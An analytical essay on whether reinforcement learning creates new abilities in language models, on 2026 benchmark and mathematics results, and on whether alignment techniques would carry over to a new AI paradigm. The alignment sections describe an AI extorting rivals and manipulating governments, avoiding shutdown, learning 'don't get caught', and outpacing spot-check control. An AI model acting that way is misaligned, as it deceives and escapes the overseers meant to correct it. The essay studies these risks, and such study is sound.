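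This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The model may have had a tiny chance of success before training, but it was too small to be useful. In other tests, however, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems but did badly on problems that needed an unconventional approach.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems so that they could control everything the models saw. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Further training never raised pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) on problems of that length, because the models could already solve nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which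 the models occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much harder.

Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing new problems as the model improves, since some that were too hard will have become solvable. This would work like the staircase functions, where learning each term makes the next one learnable. A comparison made after a single round of training would miss most of what this process could achieve.

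It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned functions f and g separately then learned f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five subproblems only if they had first studied worked examples of chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that models seldom combined maths skills they had learned separately, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems needing a new strategy. But *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle reused what they had learned in unseen combinations.

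Qu's own experiments suggest how these results fit together. A small model could reliably carry out every part of a task yet never produce a complete solution, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the parts was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

Reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, but it can also produce new abilities when the model can at least occasionally succeed or earn partial credit that leads to success. Making rare successes common can itself make long projects feasible. Suppose a project has ten stages, and a base model gets each one right once in 128 attempts. It would complete the whole project about once in 10^21 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each stage to 90%, it completes the project about 35% of the time. In practice, the trained model can complete a project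 that the base model could not, even though the base model could occasionally complete each stage. Measuring pass@k on short problems can't detect this kind of change.

These studies also used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies use, so they don't show the limits of what the largest systems can do.

### The record in 2026

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, an AI system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The standard setup is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry notes forward. OpenAI's own setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises older material when the history gets too long.

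| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March score comes from Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. The July scores come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and The Decoder, and the September scores come from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz reports the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

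ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could solve the games, but this held for less than six months.

Two of the critics' claims also look much weaker. Chollet had argued that a network with frozen parameters can't put together a new procedure for an unfamiliar situation, but Astra learned each game through its reasoning and notes while its parameters stayed fixed. LeCun had argued that language models can't predict the consequences of actions, but Astra wrote down how a game's objects behaved, in a compact notation it made up while playing, and used those rules to plan several moves ahead. As ARC Prize stresses, these games are closed and deterministic, so Astra's results don't refute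 LeCun's claims about the physical world.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, which are closer to ordinary work, and measures how often the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

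The mathematical results are the hardest to describe as better versions of what earlier models did. GPT-3 had trouble with five-digit addition. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other results from AI systems, including a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most complexity theorists had believed that hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The refutation OpenAI released in October came with a machine-checked Lean proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

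Marcus doubted that current AI could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge's guidance, and he may be right about that proof. But Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that Claude found the core of its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis with no human input. The claim that models trained on human text can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already worked out can also no longer be defended.

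### Easy questions and ordinary work

The same generation of models still makes mistakes that people rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

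Small error rates compound over a long task. If the errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will get ten steps in a row right 74% of the time, and fifty in a row 22% of the time.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores can hide large differences in practical ability. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the weaknesses in judgement are much like those other researchers have found in AI agents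 doing open-ended research.

Robotics is further behind, and LeCun could still make his point about household robots in October 2026. None of the results above involves controlling a robot, so an agent that finishes freelance projects on a computer may still be unable to load a dishwasher.

### How much came from scale?

Word in Context is a fairly clear case of scale producing an ability without a major design change. Scale alone did much less for basic language models on the first ARC-AGI test. It's harder to say what produced the 2026 results, because the companies changed many things at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't break down how much each contributed.

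The effect of memory is the easiest to isolate. OpenAI first ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its parameters, and it produced a sixth as much output.

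The better model mattered at least as much as the memory. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. There may be no correct way to divide the credit between model and memory, because remembering past reasoning helps little if the model reasons badly.

Tools can also partly make up for size. ARC Prize (2026) describes the leading entry at the halfway point of its public contest, a small open model from Tufa Labs that wrote and ran Python code to work out each game. Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and all the winning entries can run offline. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup, though the conditions weren't the same. (Small open models often learn from the output of larger ones, so scale may have contributed indirectly.)

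In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) saw the model's notation as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models. He's right that symbols seem to have helped a great deal. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a network trained by gradient descent developed the notation on its own. This looks more like evidence that training can lead to symbolic methods than that designers have to build them in.

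Proof checkers help a model with a high pass@k by picking out a correct attempt. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts is nearly useless if someone has to trust its first answer. With a checker, it can make 128 attempts and submit one that passes, which succeeds 92% of the time. Checkers also supply a reliable reward for training. This probably explains much of the gap between mathematics and office work, where nobody can check a report automatically and the first attempt often has to be good.

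Teams of agents are the hardest part to assess. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs, but that example doesn't show how much more a team can do than one agent with the same computation.

### What the record supports depends on the technique

If "one technique" means text prediction alone, the relevant evidence is older work, such as that on Word in Context and induction heads, which shows that prediction can produce new abilities and new mechanisms. The 2026 results add little, because every system behind them also had reasoning training, and most had tools or a memory.

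The record is much stronger for the language-model recipe as a whole. In eight months, successive versions went from failing almost every game in ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of them, and they began to settle famous open problems. This is a very clear counterexample to the claim that refinement only improves existing behaviour. It doesn't show that the recipe will also produce sound judgement or good robot control, since progress in those areas has been slower and the feedback is poorer.

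If "one technique" means gradient-trained networks in general, the main worry is that the abilities came from components outside the networks. Lean and Python are not neural networks, but Lean only checked the proofs, and the contest entry's model had to write the Python itself. The general abilities still seem to come mostly from what the networks learned. If "one technique" covers neural networks of any kind, the record settles nothing new, because the brain was already an example of a neural network that can do these things.

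All of this evidence concerns behaviour. Evidence of new mechanisms comes mainly from models thousands of times cheaper to train than Astra or Fable, which researchers can retrain from many random starts and study internally. Nobody has published a comparable account of what changed inside the leading models between March and November 2026, so researchers can't yet use those models' internals to rule out that they became only faster and more reliable, without gaining a new way of reasoning.

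## Whether a change of method would change the alignment problem

Most alignment researchers now work on language models, so they need to know whether their results would still apply if something else replaced language models. Paul Christiano considered an early form of this question in "Prosaic AI alignment" (2016), when no language model could yet hold a conversation. He called an AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without using qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of building such an AGI at more than 10%, and thought that aligning it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

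Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning. A system that ran a company and was rewarded for profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort rivals. Its owners would benefit only while they still controlled its hardware and its reward. Nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to train a system to carry out people's wishes instead of maximising some easily calculated number. Building prosaic AGI wouldn't show them how, since by definition it would involve no deep new understanding.

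### Reasons to work on the familiar case

Christiano put a bound on how much less valuable early alignment research is because nobody knows the details of the eventual system. He was answering the objection that this ignorance made it too early to start. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who work only on that design have a chance p that their work is useful. Knowing the design in advance would raise that chance to 1, so it would make their work at most 1/p times as valuable, or four times if p is 25%.

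The bound covers only the details of a prosaic system. Someone who gives prosaic AGI itself a 10% chance has to multiply the two probabilities, and then only one hour of work in 40 can be expected to count. Christiano had two replies. Any AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would carry over. Work also matters more if AGI comes soon, perhaps ten times more if it comes within 15 years, and an early AGI is more likely to be prosaic. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and the chance of prosaic AGI is 40% if it comes early and 10% if it comes late. The overall chance is 25%, but weighted by how much the work matters it is 37%:

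(10 × 40% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 11 ≈ 37%

He also argued that a failed attempt would be useful. If aligning prosaic AGI turned out to be impossible, people would know they couldn't catch up on safety after building it, and would have to coordinate to avoid building it.

One alignment method remained useful after a large change in AI. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of the agents' behavior they preferred. Developers later used the same idea to turn language models into chatbots. This is only one case, but it supports Christiano's claim that techniques carry over.

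### Drawing the opposite conclusion

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts the arguments that language models have no hidden planner plotting to gain power and that their training could never produce one. It takes this as evidence that language models are not on course to become AGI, whereas many people find it reassuring about AGI.

Both sides are responding to three claims that can't all be true.

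- Any AGI would contain a planner of this kind.
- Language models do not contain one, and refining them will not create one.
- Refined language models will become AGI.

Optimists reject the first claim, while the essay rejects the third. The third has become harder to reject now that systems built on language models learn unfamiliar games and settle famous conjectures. But the optimists may still be wrong, because the second claim may be the false one. More training on long tasks could produce a planner that earlier models lacked.

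### A successor that works like the brain

In two essays from June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes describes how a new method could undo existing alignment results. He doesn't believe language models will reach AGI. He expects a successor, probably in 5 to 25 years, that uses the same basic algorithms as the human brain. It would use reinforcement learning, plan with its own model of the world, and keep learning for as long as it ran.

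Byrnes's main point is that a language model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, in which seeing what people write next directly makes the model more likely to write it. People, by contrast, imitate others only when they want to. Byrnes gives invented numbers for a model's chance of writing a correct proof: 10^(−50) before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these numbers, pretraining contributes 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement.

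He thinks language models get most of their decent behaviour in the same way. Someone who writes kindly is usually not hiding a plan to betray the reader, so a model that imitates such writing usually isn't either. Training on human feedback then only needs to favour the better behaviour already there.

A brain-like system would not get this head start. It would learn what people want as a fact about the world, much as a hunter learns what deer want, and would care about it only if its reward function made it care. Programmers would have to write that function, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how. Rewarding behaviour that looks good would not be enough, because that reward is consistent with both "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught".

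Continual learning would cause further trouble because the system would keep changing after people tested it. It would also weaken a popular proposal for supervision, in which a weaker, trusted AI spot-checks a stronger one. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company. The supervisor can't judge one of the stronger AI's decisions without learning most of what went into it, so checking one decision in a thousand could take almost as much work as checking them all.

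There might also be very little time to adapt. Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 more person-years of research and about two years. He therefore wants safety work to be ready while the method still looks irrelevant.

### How much would carry over

In comments on the two essays, Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, disputes both the timing and the failure to transfer. He expects weak versions of any new method to come first, and developers to combine them with language models and with more imitation than brains use. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove, and he can't see one. Greenblatt suggests that efficiency could be the bottleneck, since an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts,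 and closing that gap would take a while. He estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play in Go took perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation.

Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument about timing. New technologies usually perform poorly at first, and Byrnes presents his own figures as guesses. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids comparable to code editors, a view that is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. He had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might remain unsolved no matter how much money was spent on it.

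Greenblatt says that human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and control (measures meant to keep an AI safe even if it is trying to do harm) would carry over straightforwardly to a new system. But they may not be enough there. Human feedback adjusts a language model slightly, often with a penalty for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. In a brain-like system, it would have to shape all the behaviour from the start, and a strong learner would have ample opportunity to exploit mistakes in the feedback. The Atari agents did learn from scratch this way, but they could do little harm in those games.

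Byrnes's argument also applies to refining language models. If they reach AGI, he expects it to be through much more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove his reasons for trusting today's models. Developers have already begun to spend as much computation on later stages of training as on pretraining. But most studies of smaller models find that reinforcement learning mainly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, so most of what language models can do may still come from imitation. The balance between imitation and reward could matter more for alignment than whether the next system is called a new paradigm.

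### The sharp left turn

Another argument for expecting alignment results to fail doesn't depend on a change of method. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that some AI will begin to generalise so well that it masters subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not generalise with its abilities. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

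1. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because the same logic underlies all of them.
2. A system that learns these lessons well enough can apply them far outside its training.
3. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards ours, since good reasoning can serve almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being shut down, so better reasoning works against the restraint it learned in training.

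Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to reproduce. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal. Similarly, Soares imagines a laboratory whose AI accepts shutdown in games and answers moral questions well, so everyone thinks alignment is easy until the turn comes. In a follow-up essay, Soares argues that current research proposals mostly neglect this problem.

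In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes reviews the replies. Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment should generalise *further* than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what we want than how to get it. Most of us have no idea how to make a super-plague, but we know we don't want one. An AI that had learned this preference could apply it to plans that nobody yet knew how to carry out. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace question the evolutionary example, arguing that humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through space.

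To assess this second reply, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as possible, and returns today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. We can't say whether she would be pleased, because the story doesn't specify exactly what she wanted. But she would certainly be surprised, and AI developers might be surprised in the same way.

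His answer to Pope and Millidge is stronger. They show that an AI with a firm desire to be helpful could apply it very widely, but not that the desire would survive as the AI repeatedly discovered new options and new ways of seeing the world. Nature corrects false beliefs through failed experiments, but it doesn't correct bad goals. People can correct them as long as they understand what the AI is doing and can still intervene. Much therefore depends on how long the AI works unsupervised.

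A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that if abilities grow smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what is missing in the next. Byrnes rephrases this, uncharitably by his own admission, as the claim that no sharp turn has happened yet and so none ever will. Earlier successes are weak evidence if the danger lies entirely at a later threshold. But Soares doesn't say where the threshold is. He says that passing certain levels of ability without a turn might change his mind, and that he hopes to recognise those levels when he sees them. Nobody can therefore check his prediction against the record of 2026, which makes it a poor forecast even if the mechanism is real.

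### How long would a new method take?

Some people who think AGI needs a new method conclude that it must be far away, leaving plenty of time for alignment. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues against this conclusion using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the rule to a commentary on show business by the journalist Albert Goldman about 60 years ago.

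Suppose a method has lasted a years, and we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The method will last at least t more years if that fraction is no more than a/(a + t), so

chance of no successor for t more years = a/(a + t)

If a method of age a has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting another t years, the chance that a successor has arrived reaches 25% at t = a/3, 50% at t = a and 75% at t = 3a. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning began, which gives two possible values for a.

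| Chance that a successor has arrived | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After transformers (a = 9) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| After deep learning (a = 16) | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

He concludes that even people who think AGI needs an advance this large should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure we have decades. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the successor to transformers will take more than 27 years, so it isn't a reason to expect one soon.

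The result depends heavily on the starting date. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* lists the definition of the thing being timed as one of the details to settle before using the rule, and here that definition is a large part of the dispute. Alexander's list includes other landmarks that could serve as the start. The 25% point is eight months away if we count from chain of thought in 2024, and almost 20 years away if we count from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967.

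The formula also uses only the age of the current method. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a successor a 2% chance of arriving within a year, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. A rule about probabilities can't be refuted by one miss or confirmed by one method's age. The gaps between his landmarks since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which might mean that progress is speeding up or that we list smaller advances when they are recent. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually help from AI, will make the wait shorter than the formula predicts.

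A successor to language models must also supply whatever they lack. If each new method had an even chance of doing so, the chance of getting the right one within three years would fall from one in four to about one in eight.

### Would laboratories switch quickly?

Alexander says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the computing power for that now exists. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would resume where it had stopped.

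Existing data centres would help. But Alexander also says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while the current one works, so the proposals they already have may be largely untested. Small tests can miss methods whose advantage appears only at scale, and today's chips suit transformers. "A few months" therefore seems optimistic unless smaller companies such as LeCun's or Sutskever's have already done much of the work.

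If Alexander is right, that is bad for alignment, because a laboratory that could move its computing power to a new method within months would have only months to find out which of its safety techniques still worked.

### Which alignment work depends on the answer

Taylor and colleagues (2016) propose that an alignment technique should still apply to systems far more capable than today's, so it shouldn't depend on the AI being ignorant of a fact it could discover or unable to think of some strategy. A technique that depends on such limits is unreliable whether the AI becomes more capable through refinement of the current method or through a new one.

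Several current approaches also depend on features of language models. Gentle training on human feedback relies on the decent behaviour a model picks up by imitation. Testing a model once before release works best if the model then stops learning. Spot checks by a weaker AI require it to judge one decision without knowing the whole project. The brain-like successor Byrnes describes would undermine all three, and so could a language model with enough reinforcement learning and continual learning. He also expects the successor to weaken regulation based on monitoring giant data centres, because he thinks one consumer graphics chip might be enough to train it.

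Research on designing rewards looks much more likely to remain useful if the method changes. Christiano saw the lack of a suitable reward as the central gap for prosaic AGI, and Byrnes still puts reward design at the centre of his revised series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). Companies that train language models with reinforcement learning already need better rewards. Byrnes also wants protocols for testing an AI in a sealed environment to be ready before any new method looks promising.

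Interpretability and control are harder to classify. Greenblatt expects them to transfer, while Byrnes doubts that people could keep up with a system that never stopped changing. Researchers could get some evidence now by developing a technique on language models and trying it on an agent like MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learned to plan without human examples. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would be more like MuZero than a language model, so a technique that failed on MuZero would be a poor choice after a change of method.
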